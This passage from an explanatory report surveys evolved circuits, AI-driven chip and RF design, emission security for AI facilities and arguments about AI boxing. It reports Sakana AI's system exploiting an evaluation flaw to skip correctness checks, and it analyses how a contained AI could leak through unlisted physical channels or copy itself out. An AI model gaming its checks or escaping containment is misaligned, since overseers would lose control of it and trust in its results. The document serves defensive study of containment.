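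The dispute is about wire length, speed, power and area, not unplanned physical effects. Even the "ground truth" in the critics' assessment is an estimate that design tools make after routing the wires. *Rethinking Chip Design with AI That Can "See"*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, describes VeoPlace, a newer method that shows a model a picture of the chip with a grid over it. This method, too, only determines where blocks should go.

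### Radio structures that engineers cannot easily read

Radio-frequency chips give a search more freedom. They need metal shapes that filter signals or pass power efficiently between parts, and engineers traditionally choose these shapes from a few textbook templates. Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton uses inverse design, which starts from the required behaviour and searches for a shape that produces it. Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025) reports that he leads a nearly $10 million programme to automate such work.

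*Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) examines structures made of square tiles, each either metal or empty. A grid of 18 by 18 tiles allows 2³²⁴ layouts, or about 10⁹⁷. A genetic algorithm fills in tiles until the structure meets its specification. The results look like QR codes, with isolated islands of metal and tiles that touch only at their corners.

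The scores come from an electromagnetic solver, a program that calculates the fields and currents in the metal. Coupling between neighbouring tiles, which a digital designer would try to suppress, is therefore part of how the structure works. But the simulation includes only the metal, the layers around it and the connections, so this search could not have found Layzell's radio signals.

The search could still exploit errors in the model used to score its designs. Full simulations are slow, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate the simulator and use it for most of the scoring. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) warns that such a substitute may be biased. It therefore judges designs by the full simulator and limits the search to a fixed number of simulator runs. This protects against errors in the substitute but not errors in the simulator.

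Some groups also build what they design. *Inverse Design of Multi-Layer Sub-Pixel-Resolution RF Passives Through Grayscale Diffusion* (2026) describes two fabricated circuit boards, one of which replaced a conventional filter whose narrow gaps broke the manufacturer's rules. *End-to-end RFIC Topology Synthesis and Design combining Reinforcement learning and Inverse Design* (2025) covers the process from specification to layout and includes measurements of finished silicon chips. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports power efficiencies above 30 per cent for amplifiers from a similar programme in California. Measuring a finished chip can expose a mistake in the simulation, but the search can adapt to that chip only if engineers feed the result back and repeat the process many times.

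Zhou and Sengupta write that researchers have hardly studied how the pixelated structures work, and that there is no established way to find the fault when one fails. They tested whether a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, could help. They gave it each layout as text, without a calculator or simulator, and asked it to describe an equivalent circuit and predict its behaviour from 20 to 100 GHz.

The model identified the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, but its numerical predictions were less accurate. The researchers measured the error as a distance on the Smith chart, a standard plot of impedance on which the largest possible error for these structures is 2. The average error was 0.30 for eight structures from the genetic algorithm, compared with 0.76 for a fixed guess of 50 ohms. It was 0.15 for five random layouts, so the designed structures were harder to predict in this small sample.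 The model also misjudged the intended frequency of all five structures designed for 40 GHz.

In a repair test, the model could change at most twelve tiles and use five simulations for each faulty structure. It improved all seven structures and brought five within specification. The repairs were evaluated with the same solver, so the test did not cover faults that appear only in manufactured chips.

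These structures and the tone discriminator are hard to understand for different reasons. The simulation of a structure contains everything that determined its score, so an engineer can inspect the current in any tile. Thompson and Layzell's simulation of the discriminator never reproduced the effect they were looking for.

### Rewriting and writing circuit descriptions

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, and software translates these descriptions into gates. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, can search through versions of such a description. A language model generates changes to the code, an evaluation program scores the new version, and a database keeps good versions as starting points for further changes.

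Replacing random mutation with a language model changes what the search can reach. Thompson's algorithm would have needed decades to change three particular bits together, but a language model can rewrite many related lines at once. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an extensive rewrite of a mathematical program that took only 15 mutations. This advantage applies to effects that the model can reason about, but the model has no comparable guide to the stray capacitance of a particular chip.

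Google used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power of an arithmetic circuit that its engineers had already optimised. AlphaEvolve found a small change that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly, and Google included the change in a forthcoming chip. The conventional software that turns Verilog into gates had independently found the same reduction.

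A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went into the next generation of TPUs. Dean may have meant the same change. The post does not describe the circuit or how anyone checked it. "Counterintuitive" could describe an unusual arrangement of ordinary logic, and nothing in the post suggests that the circuit relies on a parasitic effect.

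Other researchers use language models to write Verilog from a specification. *EvolVE* (2026) applies evolutionary search to this task. It cites several related systems, including VeriReason, which learns from the results of a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares the outputs with the expected ones. An agent can write a design, run the testbench, read the errors and try again without a physical chip.

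A completely new design is harder to check than a rewrite because there is no trusted original to compare it with. Somebody has to write down everything the circuit should do, and experts find this hard even for problems that involve nothing physical. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that specialists who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent months discovering the hidden constraints that would lead it to valid solutions.

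### What the checks take away

Engineers who rewrite part of a digital circuit can use formal equivalence checking to prove that the old and new versions compute the same thing. The software first pairs up the registers, the small memories that store values between clock ticks. It then joins the two versions so that they share the same inputs, and adds a gate that outputs 1 if their results differ. If *f* and *g* are the two versions and *a* is any input, the software looks for an *a* such that

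*f*(*a*) XOR *g*(*a*) = 1,

where XOR gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If it finds one, the engineer has an example of the error. If it proves that none exists, the versions agree for every input, including all 2⁶⁴ input pairs of a multiplier for two 32-bit numbers. Proofs about multipliers can be difficult in practice, though.

Equivalence checking assumes that gates behave as ideal logic and that a clock separates one step from the next. The tone discriminator had no clock, and its free-running loops do not define a simple function from input to output. Equivalence checking also ignores physical differences between circuits with the same logic. One such difference first made an ancestor of the discriminator respond to frequency.

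Once the gates have positions and wires, design-rule checks compare every shape with the factory's limits, such as the minimum wire width and the minimum gap between wires. Other programs check that the layout matches the intended circuit and look for electrical mistakes. These programs would probably have rejected Layzell's first NOT gate, which had no connection to the 0-volt supply, and the tracks that acted as aerials because they led to open switches.

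Timing analysis adds up the delays along each path from one register to the next. For a clock period *T*, a path passes if

*t*(register) + *t*(logic) + *t*(setup) ≤ *T*.

The three terms are the time the first register takes to put out its value, the delay through the gates and wires, and how long the value must be steady before the next clock tick. This basic form leaves out the correction for small differences in when the clock reaches each register. The software repeats the calculation for slow and fast transistors and for the extremes of voltage and temperature. A second test checks that no signal arrives too early. A loop without a register has no endpoint where the software can stop adding delays, so the software reports the loop, and the engineer must remove or justify it.

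These checks keep a digital design inside *D*, the set of configurations for which the model predicts the real circuit's behaviour. Software estimates stray capacitance from the layout and includes it in the calculation only as a delay that the design has to tolerate. Radio-frequency structures do not go through equivalence checking or this kind of timing analysis, so their main safeguards are the factory's geometric rules and the electromagnetic simulation.

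None of these checks asks what the circuit gives off. Much of the power a digital circuit uses follows the formula

*P* = *αCV*²*f*,

where *C* is the capacitance of its wires and gates, *V* the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency, and *α* the average fraction of that capacitance that charges in each cycle. Two versions with the same logic can have different values of *α*, and can draw current at different moments. Equivalence checking accepts both, even if the current of one reveals more about the data it is processing. Engineers do check that the supply voltage stays steady enough for the gates, but that is a different question from what an observer could learn from the power line. They test the emissions of finished equipment separately, against their own standards.

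AlphaEvolve's hardware search optimized for lower power, so it could change the pattern of current as a side effect. But its objectives did not reward changes that carried information.

### The margin above the rated speed

The checks also provide little information about behaviour outside the rated conditions. In *Operating Beyond FPGA Tool Limitations*, Rowlings, Tyrrell and Trefzer (2021) measured how far a conventional circuit can exceed those conditions. They placed a 32-bit multiplier at eight locations on a modern Xilinx FPGA, designed each copy to run at 50 MHz, and gave it a million random multiplications at each clock frequency tested.

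The design software estimated the maximum frequency of the eight copies at between 50.0 and 53.2 MHz. With the chip at 30 °C, the first errors appeared between 98 and 103 MHz, about twice as high. At 125 °C they appeared between 93 and 100 MHz. The paper's summary reports error-free operation at 50 °C above the maximum rated temperature, but the paper gives a rating of 85 °C and a highest test temperature of 125 °C, a difference of 40 °C.

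Rowlings and colleagues admit that their comparison is not entirely fair to the software. They ran the multipliers one at a time with unused space around them, and these conditions were easier than the worst case the software must allow for. The manufacturer may also have sold a better chip under a lower rating. The fastest grade of this chip is about 20 per cent faster than the one they bought, which could explain only part of the gap. A million multiplications also cover only about one in every 18 trillion possible input pairs, so a rare error at a lower frequency could have gone unnoticed.

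An ordinary search can't use the spare speed, because the multiplier produces the same answers at 50 and 90 MHz. The spare speed would matter if the search could change the clock, voltage or temperature and its designs were scored by measurements on the chip. Near the speed limit, errors depend on the individual chip and its surroundings, and the design tools no longer predict them.

The York team wants to use this region deliberately. It built a small controller on the chip that detects late signals and indicates when the clock should slow down. In the team's test, timing errors averaged zero up to 94 MHz and 184 between 105 and 114 MHz, and the controller's output dropped sharply as errors increased. A finished version would set the clock itself, so the circuit's speed would depend on feedback from the physical chip.

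### Where physical measurements still set the score

Engineers routinely tune software by running it on its target hardware. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel, a small program that does one heavily used calculation, on real TPUs. The search could change only the rule for dividing a large matrix multiplication into blocks, so every option gave a correct result. Each candidate rule was scored by its running time on half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes, and the researchers kept the other half for a final test. The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average and cut the total training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent.

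A second search had more freedom because it edited compiler-generated code for graphics processors (GPUs). It made one important kernel 32 per cent faster. The researchers compared each candidate with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to calculations on encrypted data and likewise describes a search that returns only correct programs to its database.

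Running time can depend on anything that affects the processor's speed, including heat and other work on the same machine. Testing a rule on matrix sizes kept out of the search can show that it works for new inputs, but not that it works on other machines. In practice, many of these physical effects vary too much between tests for a search to exploit them.

Searches of this kind have found unintended solutions by exploiting the scoring software. In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, announced a system that wrote GPU kernels and ran them on real hardware. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for some tasks. Within days, it acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in how the evaluation program handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

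Physical neural networks are closer to the Sussex experiments. In these, a physical system such as a beam of light or an analogue circuit does the calculations that a computer would normally do, and training adjusts its settings. Researchers at Cornell University demonstrated the idea in 2022 with light pulses in a crystal, a transistor circuit and a vibrating metal plate. Their method sends each input through the real system, measures the output, and uses a computer model to decide how to change the settings:

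new *x* = *x* − *η* *J*(*x*)ᵀ *g*.

Here *x* is the list of settings and *η* is the step size. *J*(*x*) is the model's estimate of how each setting affects each output, and *g* describes how the error would change with each measured output. An effect the model leaves out can still alter the measurements, so training can compensate for it. But the model can't be used to find which setting would strengthen that effect, so the effect is harder to exploit than it was for Thompson's search.

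Other training methods need no model. They change the settings slightly, measure the output again and keep the changes that help, so they can use any steady effect that the settings influence. Changing 1,800 settings one at a time would take 1,800 measurements per round, but some methods save time by changing many at once. The researchers want the training to use the physics of the device, and dependence on that particular device is an expected drawback.

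In automated laboratories, robots prepare samples, instruments measure them, and an algorithm chooses what to try next. The score is again a physical measurement, so a drifting instrument or a humid room can affect it. These searches are slower than circuit evolution. A laboratory that tested 100 samples a day would need almost seven years to match the number of tests in Thompson's experiment.

Nobody appears to have published a case in which present-day chip design, code tuning or laboratory automation produced a solution that relied on a signal from nearby equipment, as Layzell's radio circuits did. The usual tests might miss one. They compare outputs and running times, which would show that a kernel ran faster but not that the cause was an unplanned physical effect.

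## What a physical barrier must block and how it is tested

Armed forces and intelligence agencies have protected computers against physical leaks for decades, and people who plan isolated AI facilities have borrowed heavily from their standards. This work is called emission security, or TEMPEST, after an American codename. Engineers handle each carrier of information separately, because a wall that stops radio waves may block little sound.

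### Security levels for AI facilities

The usual scale for AI facilities comes from RAND, an American research institute. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, for protecting a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. In a summary with the same title, Irregular, a company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct ways to attack the weights. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, and one at SL3 can stop criminal syndicates or insiders, according to *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI. SL5 is meant for a developer that a powerful state has made a priority target.

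An air gap is not enough for SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists digital access to air-gapped networks, leaked emissions, and portable devices planted on the site among the possible attacks.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) translates the top level into requirements for buildings and equipment. It is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI developers. It describes a network with no outside connections, although encrypted links may join several sites. The weights stay in more tightly restricted "weight enclaves", each in a single facility. The draft mainly addresses spies and thieves. The task force counts an AI system that tries to copy itself out as a kind of insider threat and expects the same defences to help, but leaves measures specific to that threat for later versions.

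Official guidance for AI data centres does not yet cover physical barriers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft, covers the computing environment and leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, and staff to a separate project. NIST (2026) also scheduled workshop talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a security framework for AI data centres, so several of these documents are still being developed.

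### The carriers and their countermeasures

Researchers have demonstrated leaks through most of the carriers below, including magnetic fields that passed through metal enclosures.

The usual barrier to radio waves and magnetic fields is a closed metal box or room. The metal weakens both outgoing fields and incoming ones, such as the signals that reached Layzell's board. Thiergart and colleagues call any area that may hold protected information a Red Zone. They require radio shielding around it and shielded racks for the machines that run protected models. They also ban wireless devices and require staff to remove or disable the wireless parts of all other equipment.

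A computer draws more current when it works harder, and its power cable carries these variations out of the room. A low-pass filter lets the mains frequency through and weakens higher frequencies. Engineers can also use a motor that drives a generator, so that only a turning shaft connects the computer's circuit to the mains.

A filter can't block everything, because it has to let the power in. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines how inspectors could stop a government from secretly using AI chips in breach of an international agreement. It notes that practical filters also pass frequencies up to at least ten times that of the mains, since a tighter filter would waste power. The study proposes adding electrical noise to the frequencies the filter lets through. It also recommends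 connecting metal pipes and the cooling water inside them to the enclosure, because both conduct electricity.

A physical barrier must block sound and vibration. Secure rooms have walls rated for how well they block speech. Machines also need air between the racks and soft mountings underneath, because vibration travels well through continuous solids. Cooling water carries sound too, so MIRI suggests breaking the column by letting the water fall through air in a tank.

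MIRI estimates that a single metal panel weakens ultrasound by about 88 decibels (dB), because almost all of it bounces off the surface. Lower sounds are harder to stop, since they move the whole panel. A standard formula for thin panels gives a reduction of about 31 dB for a 1 kHz tone passing through 1 mm of steel, but only about 11 dB for a 100 Hz tone.

**Light.** Thiergart and colleagues prohibit windows unless safety codes require them. Any required windows must not open and must have optical and radio shielding. Optical fibres are harder because the facility needs them. A device at the boundary can convert the incoming light into an electrical signal and use that signal to generate new light, which carries the intended data without the other properties of the original light.

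**Heat.** Equipment takes time to warm up and cool down, so temperature can carry data only slowly. MIRI leaves heat out of its defences for this reason, but even a slow signal may be enough to leak a password. Distance and separate cooling systems help block the signal. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression systems that several secure areas share.

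**Removable media.** A disk can carry more data across an air gap than any of the emissions. In the SL5 draft, incoming data waits in a physically separate staging area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can yet reliably detect data that a sophisticated attacker designed to manipulate an AI system. Large transfers out of an enclave must go on encrypted media.

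**People.** Visitors pass through two interlocking doors, one at a time. Two authorised people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and everyone without the highest clearance needs an escort. The draft also bans cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment. These rules don't stop people from remembering what they have read, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some valuable research ideas.

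### How much a metal wall blocks

A radio wave that enters metal drives electric currents, which use up its energy. The strength of the field falls exponentially with depth. Engineers describe the fall by the skin depth, the distance over which the field drops to 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of its strength at the surface:

*δ* = √(*ρ* / (*π f μ*)),

where *ρ* is the metal's resistivity, *f* is the frequency and *μ* is the metal's magnetic permeability. Since 20 log₁₀ e is about 8.7, each skin depth absorbs 8.7 dB, and a wall of thickness *d* absorbs

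*A* = 8.7 × *d* / *δ* decibels.

The skin depth of copper is about 0.066 mm at 1 MHz. A 1 mm sheet is about 15 skin depths thick, so it absorbs 131 dB and leaves less than one three-millionth of the field. At 50 Hz the skin depth is 9.3 mm, and the same sheet absorbs about 1 dB.

A wall also reflects much of a radio wave from a distant source, but little of a low-frequency magnetic field close to its source. The better options for such a field are more distance or thick iron or steel, whose high permeability makes the skin depth smaller.

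At high frequencies the weak points are the openings. A slot interrupts the currents in the wall and acts as an aerial. Its length matters far more than its width, so a door that fails to touch its frame along 15 cm can leak badly through a gap too thin to see. For a slot of length *L*, no longer than half the wavelength *λ*, a common approximation for the remaining shielding is

*SE* = 20 log₁₀(*λ* / 2*L*) decibels.

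At 100 MHz the wavelength is 3 metres, so a 15 cm slot limits shielding to 20 log₁₀ 10, or 20 dB, however thick the metal is. The table compares the two effects, ignoring reflection and assuming that the source is far from the slot.

| Frequency | Skin depth of copper | Absorption by 1 mm | Limit set by a 15 cm slot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 Hz | 9.3 mm | 1 dB | over 140 dB |
| 25 kHz | 0.42 mm | 21 dB | 92 dB |
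| 1 MHz | 0.066 mm | 131 dB | 60 dB |
| 100 MHz | 0.0066 mm | 1,300 dB | 20 dB |
| 1 GHz | 0.0021 mm | 4,200 dB | 0 dB |

Nobody could measure an absorption of 1,300 dB, because at far lower levels of absorption the signal would already be reaching the detector by another route. MIRI cites tests in which enclosures built to NSA 94-106, an American shielding specification, attenuated signals by about 100 dB between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

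An AI data centre needs many openings for cooling air, water, power and fibre. Engineers often cover air vents with a metal honeycomb. Each cell is a tube too narrow for the targeted radio waves to travel along, and it weakens them by about 27 dB for every cell-width of depth. A cell five times as deep as it is wide weakens them by more than 130 dB. Running a wire through the honeycomb defeats this protection because the wire carries the signal through. MIRI expects 100 dB to be difficult to achieve around racks that need this much air and cabling, and proposes a cheaper enclosure with bent ducts, plus deliberate radio noise.

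### Proving a limit on leakage

Exponential decay never reaches zero, so a wall of any thickness lets a little of the field through. Shannon's formula, which gives the capacity of noisy channels like Lampson's, gives a capacity above zero for any signal power above zero. An engineer therefore can't prove that a shield stops all leakage. However, the same formula can prove an upper limit. Suppose a transmitter inside has a power of at most *P*, the barrier lets through at most a fraction *a* of it, and the noise at the receiver is at least *N*. Over a bandwidth *B*, the capacity *C* then satisfies

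*C* ≤ *B* log₂(1 + *Pa*/*N*).

No code can beat this limit, so the engineer does not need to know which code the sender uses. For weak signals, the right-hand side is close to 1.44 *B Pa*/*N*. If the noise power is at least *N*₀ in every hertz of bandwidth, then *N* is at least *N*₀*B*. The bandwidth cancels and the limit becomes 1.44 *Pa*/*N*₀, so a sender cannot exceed it by spreading the signal over a wider band.

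MIRI uses this reasoning to work out how much shielding and noise a facility needs. To keep a 1 GHz-wide band below 1,000 bits per second, the signal that gets through must be 62 dB weaker than the noise, or about 1.4 million times weaker in power. Inspectors can reach this level by thickening the shield, adding noise, or finding and removing strong transmitters.

Whether a given limit is good enough depends on what the facility protects. The table compares two rates. The first, 1.4 bits per second, is that of a 1 kHz channel whose signal is a thousand times weaker than the noise. The second, 5,000 bits per second, is within the range that MIRI is willing to tolerate.

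| What gets out | At 1.4 bits per second | At 5,000 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| A 256-bit encryption key | 3 minutes | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 kilobytes of text | 15 hours | 16 seconds |
| 1 terabyte of weights | 176,000 years | 51 years |

The weights are safe at either rate. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls them "uniquely defensible" because nobody can memorise a terabyte and a file that large is harder to steal covertly. But a key or a short set of instructions can get out at either rate, so a limit of this kind gives little protection to a facility that must prevent any short message from leaving.

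The calculation also covers only the carriers included in it. In its study, MIRI claims that the number of independent channels is finite and that its list can cover them all. It calls this a strong claim and asks readers to attack the list. A reasonable argument for the claim is that physics offers only a few ways to move a signal, such as electromagnetic fields, vibration, heat and moving matter. But the paths a signal could take are much more varied. MIRI's list includes two separate channels through the cooling water, and its defences include a glass plate under each rack that shatters if somebody drills up from a tunnel. A planner with a complete list of carriers could still miss paths like these.

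### What a certificate covers

Emission tests compare a measurement with a limit under stated conditions. Test & Measurement Tips, a trade publication, describes tests defined for distances of 1, 20 and 100 metres and run over a range of frequencies with the device turned to different angles. Most details of these tests are secret.

The distances correspond to how close an eavesdropper could get. BSI's *Availability of shielded devices*, from Germany's federal office for information security, sets these minimum requirements:

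| Distance | For information up to SECRET | For information up to CONFIDENTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 m | Level A device | Zone 1 device |
| 20 to 100 m | Zone 1 device | Zone 2 device |
| 100 to 1,000 m | Zone 2 device | Zone 3 device |
| Over 1,000 m | Zone 3 device | Zone 3 device |

Level A devices have the lowest emissions, through the air and along cables. A device that passes for one zone may be unsafe in a closer one, so the certificate applies to the device in a particular location.

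Approval applies to one exact set of equipment. BSI gives the example of a computer, screen, mouse and keyboard tested as a unit. If somebody replaces or adds a part, the set counts as new and untested, and it generally loses its approval. The rule makes sense because a new cable can act as an aerial, but an AI facility that regularly replaces failed parts would find it hard to follow.

The United States has distinguished between full certification and a weaker rating. In 2009 the website of the US National Security Agency (NSA) explained that a certified product met a 1992 standard called TEMPEST/1-92 and that its maker could keep later units up to that standard. Each product on the NSA's *Zoned Equipment* list had a zone rating based on a test of a single unit against part of the standard. The NSA noted that being on this list did not imply certification.

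The full title of TEMPEST/1-92 ends in "Electromagnetics", and the censored copy that Cryptome (1999) published has headings for electric radiation, magnetic radiation and conduction along lines. A device can meet all of the standard's limits and still leak through sound or heat, which the tests do not measure. Passing the tests also does not show that a device is immune to incoming signals, which the radio circuits picked up.

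A pass means that emissions in the tested bands were below the limit, not that there were none. The result also depends on which program the computer was running, because its currents change with the program, so another program may produce stronger emissions than those measured. Engineers can get a more general result by testing the enclosure instead, with a strong transmitter inside and a receiver outside. This test shows how much the barrier weakens any signal at the tested frequencies, and the result holds as long as the seals and doors stay in the same condition.

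Buyers often can't check a certificate. The Council of the European Union observed in 2012 that customers frequently lacked the knowledge or equipment to test what they had bought, so they had to trust the manufacturer. It suggested that they ask a national authority for official confirmation.

Protection also varies among certified rooms. The US government handles its most sensitive intelligence in rooms called SCIFs, which follow a directive, ICD 705. The Security Industry Association (2026) reports that all SCIFs in the United States must meet it by the end of 2028. But In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design, Part 2* describes a significant difference in radio shielding between rooms built to ICD 705 and rooms built to NSA 94-106. Some SCIFs are simply locked rooms, and the magazine explains that officials assess the risk before deciding which ones need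 sound or radio protection. Knowing that an AI facility meets ICD 705 is therefore not enough to determine how many decibels of protection its walls provide.

Thiergart and colleagues base their SL5 buildings on the applicable parts of ICD 705, but they have not decided whether the racks need full NSA 94-106 shielding or something weaker. Their draft lets the company's own security chief certify the building. They leave open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government approval.

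Many organisations do not have to protect against electromagnetic leakage. NIST's catalogue of security controls covers it in PE-19, but Tarleton State University's *PE-19* marks that control as discretionary for the university's systems.

### Measures that do not need a complete list

Planners can rely less on the list by using measures that work against a whole range of signals, including some nobody has thought of.

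Distance weakens signals that spread out, including radio waves, magnetic fields, sound and heat. Far from its source, a radio field falls by 20 dB for every tenfold increase in distance, and a magnetic field near a small source falls by about 60 dB. Distance does much less against signals that travel along a cable, pipe or fibre, so operators also have to limit the number of these.

Noise hides signals regardless of their code or purpose, as long as it covers the same carrier and frequencies. It must also be unpredictable, or the receiver could subtract it. MIRI proposes giving a copy of the noise to a monitoring device, which subtracts it and listens for anything left over. The study cites a test in which ordinary radios removed 39 dB of their own noise this way. Another option is to switch the noise off for moments too short for a sender to react, and listen during the gaps.

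A power filter weakens all fast variations in the current, including those caused by effects nobody has identified. A generator or battery inside the enclosure would remove the need for an outside power connection, though a battery could run a large AI system only briefly.

Short running times limit leakage through every carrier at once, because the amount leaked through a carrier cannot exceed its capacity multiplied by the running time. At 1.4 bits per second, a ten-minute run can leak about 105 bytes. The capacity of an unlisted carrier is unknown, but halving the running time still halves the most it can leak.

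Operators can also erase or destroy hardware after use so that nobody can remove stored data or recover it later, though this cannot retrieve a message that has already left. Thiergart and colleagues mention automatic erasure as a possible response to tampering. MIRI considers regular memory wipes as a way to stop a slow leak from building up over many sessions.

### What the barrier costs

The materials may be fairly cheap. MIRI estimates that enclosures, filters, noise generators and sensors for eight racks of AI chips would cost between $35,000 and $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers make most suitable power filters by hand, and the price of mass-produced filters is uncertain. The estimate comes from a three-week study, and nobody has built the design. Its author expects potential users to want to build a prototype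 and attack it before using the design.

Guards and inspections could cost far more. Taking apart ten $4 million racks would destroy or disable $40 million of equipment. As with chips, inspectors who sampled only ten would probably miss a single altered rack in a large facility, even if they recognised every alteration they saw.

Isolation also makes the computers harder to use. Under the SL5 draft, researchers can't write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave, and every program must be tested and digitally signed before it runs there. Training one model across several sites may become impractical, because the enclaves can't connect directly and large amounts of data would have to be moved on physical media.

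RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes going further for facilities that only run finished models, with one-way links and mathematically verified components. RAND says such centres could be built today, but recommends them mainly for national security, emergency response and trials, because their limited connections, fixed software and restricted access make them unsuitable for most other uses. Comer and Young (2026) present a similar concept with no networking and very few people on site. They argue that adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre brings only limited gains.

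The largest drawback may be the loss of useful output. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to limit how fast data can leave a weight enclave, so that the weights would take too long to steal even if every alarm failed. For one terabyte to take ten years to leave, the limit would have to be about 25,000 bits per second, or roughly 500 words of plain text per second. MIRI estimates that a group of racks serving customers needs several gigabits per second. At one gigabit per second, a terabyte could leave in a little over two hours.

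Such a limit would suit a laboratory whose staff read a modest number of results, but not a public service with millions of users. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have internal research in mind, and suggest saving capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave the facility. They acknowledge that the limit works only if the weights are much larger than the output people need, and that other facilities would need different protection.

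## What the circuits imply for isolating an AI system

Keeping an AI system behind a barrier until people can trust it is often called AI boxing. People who doubt that boxing would work tend to cite the evolved circuits, but the main texts on the subject rely on them much less than the popular version of the argument suggests.

### How the argument took shape

In early online discussions, people sometimes cited the experiments from memory. One commenter mentioned an evolved radio. When someone asked for a source, the commenter looked for one, said the circuit had actually been for voice recognition, and pasted an account of Thompson's tone discriminator. The evolved radio and the tone discriminator are both real experiments, so the first memory may well have been right. The pasted account also repeated the popular errors about the number of cells, and wrongly described the circuit as failing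 when certain cells lost power, although Thompson had clamped them.

Academic papers on boxing paid a lot of attention to what a system might tell people. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions, and concluded that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, defined an "AI confinement problem" and proposed a protocol for a more secure environment. He claimed only that the protocol might delay the harm from a very capable system while people benefited from its answers.

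In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) recommends putting a boxed AI system inside a metal mesh, because the system might produce radio waves simply by running computations that move electrons in particular patterns. A designer who assumed that a machine without arms could not affect the outside world would have missed this channel. The mesh blocks the radio waves, but Bostrom wonders "how many other similarly subtle vulnerabilities might exist".

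Bostrom doesn't mention the circuits in that passage. The popular argument combines it with a box in the next chapter, headed "Strange solutions from blind search", where he uses the circuits to make a different point. A powerful search may satisfy its formal criterion in a way the user never intended, so a person who asks for a plan and follows it could cause a disaster. This warning is about the criterion given to the search, and it would apply even to a system that wasn't isolated.

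Bostrom's description of the tone discriminator is mostly accurate. His estimate that a human design would be ten to a hundred times larger matches what Thompson told Taubes, though Thompson's paper was more cautious. His account of the oscillator experiment differs more from what Bird and Layzell reported. The radio circuit's output was weak and fluctuated in frequency, but Bostrom writes that the circuit amplified the computers' signal "to produce the desired oscillating output". He leaves out the ten runs that produced real oscillators. He also writes that the researchers first concluded that the circuit "should not work", which is not in their paper.

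Another slip by Bostrom matters more for isolation. The oscilloscope was part of the NOT gate's circuit, but Bostrom writes that some circuits "sensed whether the motherboard was being monitored with an oscilloscope". A reader could easily picture a circuit that detected an observer and changed its behaviour in response. Bostrom describes the soldering iron in the same way, but neither circuit had evolved to detect whether the equipment was connected.

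Later retellings simplify further. How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots*, which connects the experiment to Bostrom, says the search was supposed to make an oscillator but instead "built a radio." These errors don't undermine the basic point that a search used effects its designers hadn't listed.

In two papers, James Babcock, János Kramár and Roman Yampolskiy treat containing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human ability across most tasks, as an engineering problem. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), they want a container to prevent all unintended input and output, including communication by radio interference, but they don't mention the circuits. In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), they attribute to futurists the idea that ordinary components might act as radios, and list it alongside log files that "hack the brains" of their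 readers. They concede that such attacks may seem unlikely and call known software flaws a more pressing concern. Ordinary components had, however, already acted as a radio receiver at Sussex fifteen years earlier.

### What follows from the premises

Put together from these texts, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Automated search has used physical effects that its designers had not listed.
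2. A capable AI system could search for such effects at least as well.
3. Engineers build a barrier against the channels on a list.
4. Therefore nobody can know that the list is complete, or that the barrier blocks everything.

The experiments support premise 1 well. Premise 2 is less certain, because the evolved circuits came from a kind of search that an isolated system may not be able to carry out. Premise 3 is only partly true. Distance, noise and short running times work against many signals that nobody has listed, but people who design these protections still have to assume something about how the signals travel.

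Lampson had already doubted in 1973 that anyone could identify every channel in a moderately complex system, so the conclusion doesn't depend on the circuits. But the experiments show that an incomplete list is a practical problem as well as a logical one, because a simple algorithm used channels that nobody had listed.

"Nobody has proved that this barrier works" is a much weaker claim than "this barrier will probably fail". Call the three conditions for a leak through an unlisted channel *C* (a channel with enough capacity exists), *F* (the system finds it and can use it) and *L* (something outside receives the signal and acts on it). The probability of a leak is

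*p*(leak) = *p*(*C*) × *p*(*F* given *C*) × *p*(*L* given *C* and *F*).

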